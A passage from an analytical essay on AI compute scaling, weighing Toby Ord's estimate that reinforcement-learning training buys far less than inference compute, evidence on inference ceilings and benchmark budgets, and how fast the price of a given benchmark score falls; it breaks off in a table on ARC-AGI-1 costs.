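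Ord recognises this and says RL unlocked the longer chains of thought. His percentages measure how much performance a customer would lose by refusing to pay for longer thinking, which suits his argument about cost. They don't measure what another tenfold increase in RL training would do. Ord calls a comparison between successive reasoning models "even more important", but newer models have other improvements too, so outsiders can't cleanly isolate the effect of RL training.

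### Where the 10,000-fold estimate comes from

To assess the effect of further RL training, Ord went back to the two charts in OpenAI's announcement of o1. Both show AIME scores over roughly a hundredfold increase in compute, one for compute used while answering and the other for compute used in RL training. Ord read off approximately these scores.

| | Score at the start | Score after 100 times the compute | Points gained per tenfold increase |
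|---|---|---|---|
| More inference | 20% | 80% | 30 |
| More RL training | 33% | 66% | 16.5 |

The RL line is a little over half as steep as the inference line. If it were exactly half as steep, RL would need twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. Going from 20% to 80% takes two tenfold increases in inference, so it would take four in RL training, or 10,000 times the compute. Using the scores in the table without rounding gives about 4,300 times, which is reasonably close given how roughly the charts can be read. Ten times more RL training gives about the same gain as three times more inference, because the square root of ten is about 3.2.

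Ord checked this against OpenAI's next two models. A chart from the o3 launch shows a score on another version of the AIME rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL training, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase. That is close to the slope for o1, but three of the four tenfold increases on the chart are from o1's training, so only the last one is new evidence.

Ord also compared token use. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much RL training as o1, which would explain the threefold gap in tokens between them. He found the same gap between o3 and GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench. This would fit his rule if GPT-5 had ten times o3's RL training, but OpenAI hasn't said whether it did, so this comparison shows only that the rule could be right.

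Ord then estimated how much more RL training it would take to match one of the old jumps between GPT models, each of which took about 100 times more pre-training compute. Matching a jump through inference alone had been estimated to take about 1,000 times more compute. By his estimate, RL training needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, so it would take about 1,000,000 times more. For a model like Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips, he calculates that this would mean replacing every chip with five data centres and using five years of the world's electricity.

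That figure is much less certain than the 10,000 because it multiplies one rough exchange rate by another. If the RL line were two-thirds as steep as the inference line rather than half as steep, it would be about 30,000, which is still enormous but more than 30 times smaller.

### When another tenfold increase is worth buying

Once RL training costs as much as pre-training, the next tenfold increase in RL makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. Whether a company should still pay for it depends on how much it spends on serving customers. Suppose pre-training costs $1 billion and the company will spend $5 billion answering questions over the model's lifetime. It can get the same improvement from either ten times more RL or three times more inference. Tripling inference would add $10 billion.

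| RL spending before and after | Extra cost of the RL | Extra cost of tripling inference instead |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $100 million | $90 million | $10 billion |
| $100 million to $1 billion | $900 million | $10 billion |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $9 billion | $10 billion |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | $90 billion | $10 billion |

In this example, RL is still slightly cheaper in the third row, even though RL has already caught up with pre-training. The same is true for any company whose inference bill is more than four and a half times its pre-training bill. A company with few customers would do better to stop a step earlier, and no company in this position would pay for the last row. So Ord's numbers are compatible with one more worthwhile increase, which he also allows for, but leave little room for further increases.

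### How much rests on the slope

Epoch AI agrees that when a model can solve a task with more inference, using that inference often seems more efficient than doing more RL training. It doubts the size of the gap because Ord estimated it from a few points on charts with unlabelled axes. *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* (2025), the preprint version of his argument, has not been peer reviewed.

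Small changes in the slope matter a lot because the estimate is an exponent. To gain 60 points, a model needs the following increases in RL compute:

| Points gained per tenfold increase in RL | Increase in RL needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000,000 times |
| 15 | 10,000 times |
| 20 | 1,000 times |
| 30 | 100 times |

OpenAI may also now get more improvement from each increase in RL training than it did with o1 and o3. When it trained those models, RL was a small part of the total cost, so OpenAI had little reason to use it efficiently. Epoch AI thinks RL methods have probably improved considerably since then, largely through better and more varied training tasks.

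*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compares RL methods on open models, using more than 400,000 hours of chip time. On Epoch AI's reading, the paper's best method has more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used older method. If OpenAI found an equally large improvement, its 10,000-fold requirement would fall to about a hundredfold, the same as for inference. But the experiments used much less compute than o1 or o3, and nobody outside the company knows which method OpenAI started from.

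There is also a problem with one of Ord's explanations for the shallow slope, which works only if RL becomes less efficient as training goes on. He notes that RL gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information from each unit of compute as pre-training does, since a long answer may earn only a mark of right or wrong. But if RL needed 10,000 times as much compute at every stage, its line would move four tenfold steps to the right on a logarithmic axis and stay equally steep.

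It might, because answers grow longer during training. In DeepSeek's R1 paper, the average length rose roughly linearly, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If the compute per training step grows in proportion to the number of steps so far, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps. A hundred times more compute then allows only ten times as many steps, which halves the slope. Ord's figures imply that RL's slope is only a third of pre-training's, so longer answers would explain part of the gap. A developer that kept answers short during training could avoid some of this reduction in slope.

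### Curves that flatten, and limits that move

A straight line on a chart of test scores has to bend eventually, because no score can go above 100%. Khatri and colleagues therefore fitted their results with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model gets right after RL training with compute C, and R₀ is the share it got right before that training. A is the share it would approach with unlimited RL compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how quickly R rises.

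B was about 2 for their best method. At that value, the model goes from 10% to 90% of its possible gain as compute increases ninefold, and a further tenfold increase adds little. With an older training formula, B was 1.77, and the same rise took a twelvefold increase. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of a run on a model with 8 billion weights closely predicted the run's results at 100,000 hours.

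Most of these experiments capped thinking at 12,288 tokens, so they come close to testing whether more training helps at a fixed length. Under the cap, the models kept improving for a long time, then levelled off. But a model that starts with short answers can write longer ones within the cap as training goes on, so some of the improvement may have come from using more tokens.

Some changes also raised the ceiling. Doing one part of the calculation at higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. A larger model outperformed the smaller one using a sixth of the RL compute. Khatri and colleagues kept the model and the training problems the same along each curve, whereas AI companies change both.

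Recent company reports show long, steady gains without an obvious ceiling. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes scores rising linearly with the logarithm of RL compute over thousands of training steps. But during those steps, the company repeatedly doubled the maximum answer length, from 8,000 tokens to 128,000. It started low to save compute while the model was still weak, so the increases don't show that the gains would otherwise have stopped. But because the limit rose during training, the report can't show that training alone would have been enough.

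The straight lines and the S-curves may describe the same process. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight on a logarithmic axis, and that nobody can locate the ceiling reliably until a run gets close to it. OpenAI's charts for o1 might therefore show a line that continues for several more tenfold increases or one that was about to bend. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also warns about forecasting from either shape, because its fitted curves predicted later training better or worse depending on the training problems and the subject of the test.

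### Tests that try to hold thinking constant

Accuracy and the length of a model's reasoning tend to rise together during training. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) followed a model through RL training for programming contests and found that accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the average number of reasoning tokens. Ord would expect this, but we can't tell from it how accuracy would have changed if the reasoning had stayed the same length.

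*Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) gets closer by separating the token limit during training from the limit during testing. It trained models on mathematics with different limits, then gave them all 4,096 tokens at test time. On problems like those in training, raising the training limit above 256 tokens made no clear difference. On unfamiliar types of problems, performance kept improving as the training limit rose. Training with longer reasoning therefore seems to help even when the test limit is fixed. Some of the benefit could still come from longer reasoning at test time, since a model trained to stop after 256 tokens may not use the other 3,840.

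*Budget Internalization* (2026) describes RL with a fixed budget as trading the benefit of extra inference for accuracy within the budget. A developer who trains this way might get a cheaper model that improves less when a customer pays for more inference.

Meta's results are the clearest sign of RL improving a model without longer answers. Meta penalised its Muse Spark model for thinking time during RL training. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that on tests such as the AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with "significantly fewer tokens", and then improved further by lengthening its answers again. Training did replace some inference in the middle phase, but the best performance still came after the answers grew again. Meta doesn't give enough detail to calculate an exchange rate like Ord's.

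Comparisons between released models support this. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to get roughly 27% of FrontierMath problems right, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December, almost nine times fewer. By Ord's rule, saving that many tokens would have required about 75 times as much RL. Either OpenAI increased RL very quickly, its methods improved, or much of the saving came from elsewhere. GPT-5.2 also costs about three times as much per token, which may mean that it is a larger model and does more computation per token.

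The strictest way to hold thinking constant is to allow none, so that a model has to reach its answer in a single pass through its network, the calculation that normally produces one token. Epoch AI notes that what models can work out in a single pass appears to be improving exponentially, so tasks that once needed a long chain of thought might later need a much shorter one. This is evidence against the idea that models now improve only by thinking longer. It is weaker evidence that more RL helps, because Epoch AI says that RL doesn't seem to be driving the trend, which may depend on larger models, and these cost more per token.

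### Whether RL adds abilities or makes old ones reliable

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project objected to Ord that an exchange rate between RL and inference makes sense only if both can reach the same result. More inference eventually stops helping any given model, and Kokotajlo argued that the purpose of RL is to raise the level at which that happens. He asked whether Grok 4 without its RL training could match the finished model with a hundred times as much inference.

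Ord replied that most of RL's benefit still comes from making longer answers useful, and that customers have to pay for those answers. Epoch AI takes a position between them, saying that RL has made possible some tasks that earlier models couldn't do with any amount of inference, including many of METR's, but that those tasks often inherently need more steps. Kokotajlo expects customers to pay more for such tasks because they are worth more, but Ord doubts that ordinary subscribers will.

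Researchers test for new abilities by giving a model many attempts at each problem. If its chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024. If the base model (the model before RL training) solves as many problems as the RL-trained model when given enough attempts, then RL has made the model more reliable without widening what it can do.

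In 2025 Yue and colleagues found that base models did catch up in this way. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) lists many later studies with the same result, along with evidence that base models already check their work and go back to correct mistakes. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school-level mathematics problems that a small model got right only after RL training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

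Training can even reduce the number of problems a model solves when given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem half the time and another 1% of the time. Training raises the first to 95% and lowers the second to zero. The average score on a single attempt nearly doubles, but with 1,024 attempts the base model solves both problems and the trained model only one.

Cheng and colleagues trained open models with 12 and 14 billion weights on mathematics. The most common result, especially on mathematics tests, was a higher score with one attempt and a lower score with 1,024 attempts. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the larger model had rarely solved before training, that model's score rose from 4% to 10% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

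They also sorted the larger model's solutions by strategy. RL training reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.2 to 2.7, but 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to prove that the base model would never have used that strategy. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that RL can widen or narrow the range of problems a model solves in a given number of attempts by changing only how often it uses the strategies it already has.

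Agents may gain more from training. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents to use tools and found that their lead over the base model grew as both got more attempts, whereas in mathematics the lead usually shrinks. Most of the improvement came from how the agents used information they had looked up. Small improvements at each step could matter more for agents because they have to get a whole sequence of steps right to finish a task.

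A model also learns nothing from a problem it never solves, because every attempt gets the same score. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this as the reason ordinary RL stays within the base model's limits. It proposes a curriculum that moves the model on to harder problems in stages.

Even if RL only makes existing abilities reliable, it can save a lot of inference by replacing many attempts with one. But in that case, its gains run out once the model reliably does everything it could previously do only by luck, and further progress depends on a better base model.

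Pre-training and RL are harder to separate than Ord's exchange rates suggest. Shen and colleagues trained small models on records of human chess games, then used RL to teach them chess puzzles. Models that had seen more games during pre-training improved more with each tenfold increase in RL. On hard puzzles, RL also led the models to choose correct moves they had almost never chosen before, though it reinforced some wrong moves too.

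As total compute grew, the best share of it to use for RL rose from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million weights. But with 16 attempts per puzzle, RL did little for the larger models, and more pre-training was often the better use of compute.

Shen and colleagues found the same link between pre-training and RL in a language model with a billion weights trained on mathematical text. Frontier models are far larger, so the numbers may not apply to them. But if the link holds, the slope Ord measured for o1 isn't a fixed property of RL, and a company that returned to bigger pre-training runs would also get more from its RL.

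## How far can more inference take a fixed model?

After training ends, the main way to get more out of a model is to use more compute at inference. How much this helps depends largely on whether someone can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Scores can keep rising while compute grows a thousandfold or more if a computer can check the answers, but they usually stop rising much earlier if nobody can check them.

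### Many attempts and a reliable checker

If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time therefore has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Another 100 attempts raise the chance to 87%, and 100 more to 95%.

For a single problem, the returns shrink quickly. A benchmark behaves differently because its problems vary widely in difficulty. Suppose it has five equally large groups of problems. The model solves each problem in the first group in 10% of attempts, each in the second in 1%, each in the third in 0.1% and each in the fourth in 0.01%. It never solves any in the fifth.

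| Attempts per problem | Share of problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 100 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 73% |
| 100,000 | 80% |
| 1,000,000 | 80% |

From 10 to 1,000 attempts, each tenfold increase adds about 20 points because the model solves another group of problems. That part of the curve is a straight line on a logarithmic axis. The score stops rising at 80% because more attempts can't help with problems the model never solves.

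Using the model's average success rate here would give far too high a forecast. The model succeeds in 2.2% of attempts overall, so the formula would predict that 100 attempts will solve 89% of the problems. The true figure is 35%.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024), which METR quotes in its July 2026 note on measuring ability, found a similar pattern in real models. The share of problems solved at least once kept growing as attempts increased 10,000-fold, often in close to a straight line with attempts on a logarithmic axis. AlphaCode, an older programming system, solved almost 0% of problems with one attempt, over 15% with 1,000, and over 30% with a million, so roughly doubling the share solved took a thousand times as many attempts.

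Some tasks, such as making a program run faster, have a score instead of a right answer. If the scores of separate attempts follow a bell curve, the best of 10 attempts is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 100 is 2.5 above, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds less than the one before, even if the best attempt is always identified correctly.

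### When nobody can check the answer

Without a checker, one option is to run the model many times and take the most common answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time. With enough attempts, the vote will almost always be right. But if one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, more attempts make the vote almost certain to be wrong. In both cases, more attempts stop changing the result once the vote has settled on the model's most frequent answer.

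A second model can score the answers, but generating more answers also produces more wrong ones that get high scores. Bradley Brown and colleagues found that both this method and majority voting stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

McFadyen and colleagues used more recent models to measure the value of a checker. They let each model submit answers repeatedly during a single run. In some runs the model was told whether each answer was right, and in the others only that its answer had been saved. The table shows the percentage points gained after the first submission.

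| Test | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions in many subjects | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| TerminalBench, tasks at a command line | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| HealthBench, medical conversations | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Only the differences in the first two rows were statistically significant. Feedback probably mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam because the models had no tools there, whereas on the programming and mathematics tests they could run code and find some of their own mistakes.

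The scores in the column without feedback are still generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, whereas someone using the model would have to know which one to keep. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most of the tests. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro didn't fall. In a small pilot, another language model chose among the submissions and recovered much of the loss on some tests.

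### Where the curves level off

METR sets token limits high enough for success rates to stop rising. This works only if the rates level off at a budget METR can afford.

McFadyen and colleagues called a curve flat if, between half the largest budget and the full budget, the score rose at a rate of less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. A model that went from 60% to 60.2% over that last doubling would count as flat, because its rate is about 0.7 points per tenfold increase, while one that reached 60.5% would count as still rising.

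By that standard, all six models levelled off on HealthBench within 16,000 tokens but were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while most of the newer ones continued to improve, though the test included only 12 problems.

Many of the curves flattened more because the models kept repeating their answers than because they ran out of tokens. Without feedback, over 90% of runs on every test except TerminalBench ended because of one of the study's stopping rules, which ended a run once the model had given essentially the same answer three times in a row. A different setup might have pushed some of the models to try something else.

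AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in March 2026 that older agents' performance on its cybersecurity tasks had levelled off quickly as their inference budgets grew. These agents lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long stretches, so larger budgets mostly added expense. Models released since November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed.

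MIRI also finds that the largest useful token budget has grown over time, but sees no consistent trend in how much models gain from each token. Newer models may gain no more from each token than older ones but keep improving up to larger budgets. More training, including RL, helps raise the performance level at which they stop improving.

Starting fresh attempts can also get a model past a plateau. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor*, Joel Becker of METR and a co-author recall that scores for o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept rising on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning research tasks, as METR collected more attempts. METR staff had expected the scores to level off. Scores within a single RE-Bench attempt usually do. A program that starts fresh attempts and keeps the best one avoids this, but only because the agents can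 see their scores as they work.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known claim of a hard limit came from Apple in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues gave reasoning models puzzles whose difficulty they could raise gradually. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Beyond a certain number of discs, accuracy fell to zero. As the number of discs approached that point, the models began using fewer reasoning tokens, even though they had not reached their token limit.

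Critics, including Alex Lawsen in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), objected to the design. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, and the models had to write out every one. Fifteen discs take 32,767 moves, or about 164,000 tokens even at five tokens a move, but the models were limited to 64,000. The Apple team also marked the models wrong for failing to solve versions of a river-crossing puzzle that had no solution. Lawsen found that models could write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of discs.

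The token limit doesn't explain everything, because models were already failing at around ten discs, where the 1,023-move solution fits easily within the limit. Occasional errors might explain much of the rest. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete all 1,023 correctly only 36% of the time, and at 99.5% it would almost never do so. This is a real weakness in models working without tools, but it is much weaker evidence that a model with a command line would reach its limit at the same point, since that model can use a program for the repetitive part.

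### When the reasoning no longer fits

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. GPT-5.6 Sol's holds about a million tokens. If a run grows longer than that, the software has to replace earlier work with a summary, and the model may lose a detail it later needs. Scores will probably rise more slowly with additional tokens after that point. Most published curves of score against tokens for longer chains of thought stop before the context window is full.

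McFadyen and colleagues summarised a run's context whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. Scores on several tests kept rising at budgets of many millions of tokens, so summarising doesn't stop progress altogether. But those budgets count what the model reads as well as what it writes, and an agent rereads its context at each step. With 100,000 tokens of context, rereading alone uses 10 million tokens over 100 steps, so a run of that size may have needed only a few summaries.

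### Tests that stop the model too early

A score can also look like a ceiling because the tester stopped spending on inference. Becker and his co-author would let an AI keep working until its performance levels off or, if cost matters, until it has cost more than a person would for the same task. They think many benchmarks stop well before either point.

WeirdML has 19 unusual machine learning problems. Each would take a person a few hours, which is hundreds of dollars' worth of work, while agents spend at most a few dollars per run. On PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce published research papers, people with machine learning PhDs scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long.

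More time wouldn't necessarily have closed that gap, because the best models of early 2025 levelled off on PaperBench after a few hours. Becker and his co-author expect 2026 models to do better with a larger budget, but haven't tested this. Agents also sometimes stop before their time runs out. PostTrainBench gives them ten hours to train a small language model, and several models stopped after two to four hours on average. Longer runs tended to score higher, although that could be partly because more capable agents keep working for longer.

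AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. McFadyen and colleagues found that going beyond the usual budgets added only 1.3 points on TerminalBench and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro, but they started much higher, at the top of the usual range, which is about 7 million tokens for one benchmark and 16 million for the other. Some published TerminalBench runs stop at around 900,000 tokens, so whether the benchmark understates a model's capability depends on the budget the evaluator chose.

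Gains on the other tests varied just as much. Raising the token budget from the usual 1 million to 10 million added an average of 12 points on FrontierMath, and raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added the same on Humanity's Last Exam. HealthBench scores barely rose with more than 600 times the usual budget.

### Whether AI gains as much from tokens as people gain from time

In autumn 2026, Ord asked whether an AI gains as much from ten times the tokens as a person gains from ten times the time. By definition, a person given ten times the time can finish a task ten times as long.

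AISI's cybersecurity results suggest that current models gain less from extra tokens. When AISI raised the token budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million, the longest tasks that frontier models could complete 80% of the time grew about sevenfold, from roughly 2 hours to 14. For another recent model, the length grew sixfold, from 40 minutes to 4 hours. At those rates, doubling the task length takes about three times as many tokens, and ten times as many tokens lets a model complete tasks that would take a person only four to four and a half times as long.

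AISI also looked at the fewest tokens any agent had needed for each task. This number rose in proportion to human time raised to a power of between 0.7 and 1.0, so doubling the length of a task multiplied the tokens by between 1.6 and 2. The calculation leaves out tasks no agent solved and uses only the best agent's luckiest run on each of the others. Long tasks may therefore not inherently need a disproportionate number of tokens, even though any one model needs disproportionately more to do them reliably.

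The exponent is still provisional, and AISI has yet to publish the full analysis. AISI's illustrative figures are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. Those figures rise faster than an exponent of 1.0 allows.

### Longer thinking or more agents

McFadyen and colleagues compared a single long run with ten independent runs that each got a tenth of the tokens. They counted the ten runs as a success if any of them was right.

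| Test | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs become better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million tokens |

The large gains in the top two rows come from tests where users would have the most trouble identifying the right answer. In the other three rows, splitting the token budget across several runs helps only when each run has enough tokens to make progress. The advantage of splitting has also been shrinking with newer models. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

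Agents that talk to each other might do better, because one can build on what another has found. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) describes Anthropic's Claude Research, in which a lead agent assigns parts of a question to other agents. It beat a single agent by 90% on Anthropic's own test and cut the time for complex queries by up to 90%. But it used 3.75 times as many tokens, and a single agent given that many tokens would probably have achieved some of the improvement.

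A group of agents also has more room to think, since each has its own context window. But reading everything the others wrote would fill those windows too, so the agents have to exchange summaries, which can lose details just as one agent's summary of its own earlier work can. Epoch AI expects the biggest gains on tasks that split into parts with little shared context, and believes most economically important tasks are like this. Even on these tasks, if a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, adding agents can't cut the total time below a tenth of what one agent would take.

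OpenAI has gone much further with groups of agents. In September 2026, it said that 10,000 of them had worked together to solve a famous mathematics problem in a few days. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, with tools for sending messages, and that Noam Brown called this behaviour "a very difficult thing to train". A swarm's success is therefore partly a result of training. It also doesn't show how one agent would have done with the same number of tokens and more time.

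In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Ramez Naam doubts that swarms of agents will lead to much greater intelligence. He argues that adding agents helps with speed, but that the benefit on harder problems shrinks very quickly and may disappear. He admits that there is less experimental data than he would like. His projection to a billion agents goes far beyond any experiment, and training agents to cooperate could change how the benefit scales. For now, the results from separate runs support his view, at least for work where each step depends on the last.

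### Reporting a curve instead of a score

All this makes a single benchmark score hard to interpret. METR's note treats ability as a function, s(x), that gives the score an agent reaches when someone spends x on it, so a benchmark score is one point on the curve. x can be measured in dollars, tokens or hours, as long as it includes everything, such as what is spent on running experiments.

Two invented agents show how much the choice of point matters.

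| Spending per task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | 30% |
| $10 | 50% | 48% |
| $100 | 52% | 66% |
| $1,000 | 52% | 80% |

A scores slightly higher than B in a test with a $10 limit. B scores much higher if the test continues until the scores level off, although B may not have levelled off even at $1,000. A reaches 50% at a lower cost than B, but it never reaches 60%, so it has no result when the measure is the cost of reaching that score.

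METR also describes a way to account for how much the score is worth to the user. A user who values each percentage point at $2 does best with A, at $10 a task, while one who values each point at $20 does best with B, at $100. Neither would pay for the $1,000 run. Some points may also be worth more than others, since going from 95% to 100% reliability can matter far more than going from 40% to 45%.

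The curve depends on how the tester divides the money between tasks. Giving every task $10 produces a different curve from letting the agent spend an average of $10 per task, with less on easy tasks and more on hard ones.

McFadyen and colleagues make a similar case for curves, as does Noam Brown in a 2026 talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*. The budget can also change how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in its cybersecurity time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million.

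The obstacle is cost, because the most expensive runs are often the most informative. On MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models couldn't. AISI is working on ways to predict high-budget results from cheaper runs. That will be hard if real benchmarks resemble the one with five groups of problems, where the scores at 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts lie on a straight line and can't be used to predict that the score will level off at 80%.

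## How fast does the price of a given capability fall?

An AI company pays for inference every time someone uses its model, but the price of a given result can fall. If a task takes $100 of inference today and a newer model can do it for $10 next year, the high cost was temporary. Most estimates suggest that the lowest price for reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of about five to thirteen each year. However, the cost of setting a new benchmark record has been rising, and chip shortages could keep the largest models expensive.

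### Why the same result gets cheaper

Smaller models account for much of the fall in price. Chips must fetch and use a model's active weights for every token, so a model with fewer active weights is cheaper to run. Developers can distil an expensive model's abilities into a smaller one. Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match a frontier model's performance within about a year.

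Shorter reasoning also saves money. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning tokens accounted for a median of 94.7% of the cost of a run, so halving them would cut the cost of a typical run by about 47%. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.

Companies have also found faster ways to serve the same model. While a model is writing, its chips spend more time fetching weights from memory than calculating. A company can answer hundreds of users at once, so that each fetch serves all of them. It can also use a small model to predict the next few tokens and the large model to check all the predictions in one pass. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that this second method raises total output by 1.6 to 2 times. Better chips also cut the cost of a given amount of computation by about 30% a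 year.

Prices can also fall because sellers accept smaller profits. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced an 80% price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest current model, and credited greater efficiency. GPT-5.6 itself helped rewrite the low-level programs that run on the chips, and Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that this and related work cut serving costs by 20%. The rest of the price cut must have come from other improvements or lower margins. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that cheaper Chinese open-weight models were putting pressure on OpenAI. The flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, didn't get cheaper.

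### What the estimates measure

The simplest estimate compares the cost of two models at the same score. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2 used almost nine times fewer tokens than o4-mini had eight months earlier, but each token was more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold. At a steady pace, that would be a fall of about fivefold a year, though this estimate is based on one test and one pair of models.

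Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, used many more models. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. They then estimated how the cost of a given score changed between April 2024 and November 2025, leaving out any model that an earlier one beat on both price and score. The cost fell each year by a factor of about 5 on GPQA Diamond and 12 on the practice AIME. They also estimated a fivefold fall on SWE-bench Verified, but from so few models that the data are consistent with no fall.

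For open-weight models, whose prices should stay close to the cost of running them, the price of a given score fell four- to fivefold on both GPQA Diamond and the AIME. After removing the effect of cheaper chips, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a fall of about threefold a year to better models and software.

Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI found a faster decline in *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026). According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, they tracked the lowest cost of reaching each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, counting every token used. That cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, OpenAI's o3 reached a certain score on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for 0.04 cents.

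*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) covers the whole market instead of the cheapest model. When models are tracked individually, prices per token fell only 7% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, because companies rarely cut the price of an existing model. Adjusted for capability, prices fell about 40% a year, because new models were more capable but cost about as much as the ones they surpassed.

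| Estimate | What it follows | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, FrontierMath | Two OpenAI models with the same score | About 5 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cheapest models for a given score on three tests | Roughly 5–10 times |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests | 13 times |
| Zhu | List price per token across the market, adjusted for capability | 1.7 times |

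Zhu's figure is lower partly because it gives a rarely used model the same weight as a popular one. It also leaves out any savings from using fewer tokens. The decline came entirely in 2025, mostly in a few months when new models appeared, and the index was flat from January to July 2026. Luna's price cut came on 30 July, too late to affect the index much.

Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, which is closer to what a customer cares about. The estimated trend depends on the period and the size of the regression window. In one estimate, the price rises by about 36% a year from April 2025. In another, it more than doubles from September 2025, and in a third, it falls by about 38% a year from March 2026. The uncertainty range for each estimate includes zero. Zhu had token counts for each model only from the summer of 2026, so applied them to every earlier month. A November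 revision of the paper withdrew the per-task result from the August version.

This doesn't contradict the 13-fold estimate, because Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest way to reach some score in Emberson and Roodman's data. But it means nobody has shown the same rapid fall for a typical customer's tasks.

### The ARC-AGI-1 puzzles

The ARC-AGI-1 results suggest a much faster fall. Gemini 3.1 Pro was out by March 2026, about 15 months after OpenAI previewed o3, and scored 98% at 52 cents a puzzle. The rate of decline depends greatly on which of o3's two runs we start from.

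| Starting point | Cost per puzzle then | Total fall to 52 cents | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 with 1,024 attempts | $4,560 | 8,800 times | 1,400 times |
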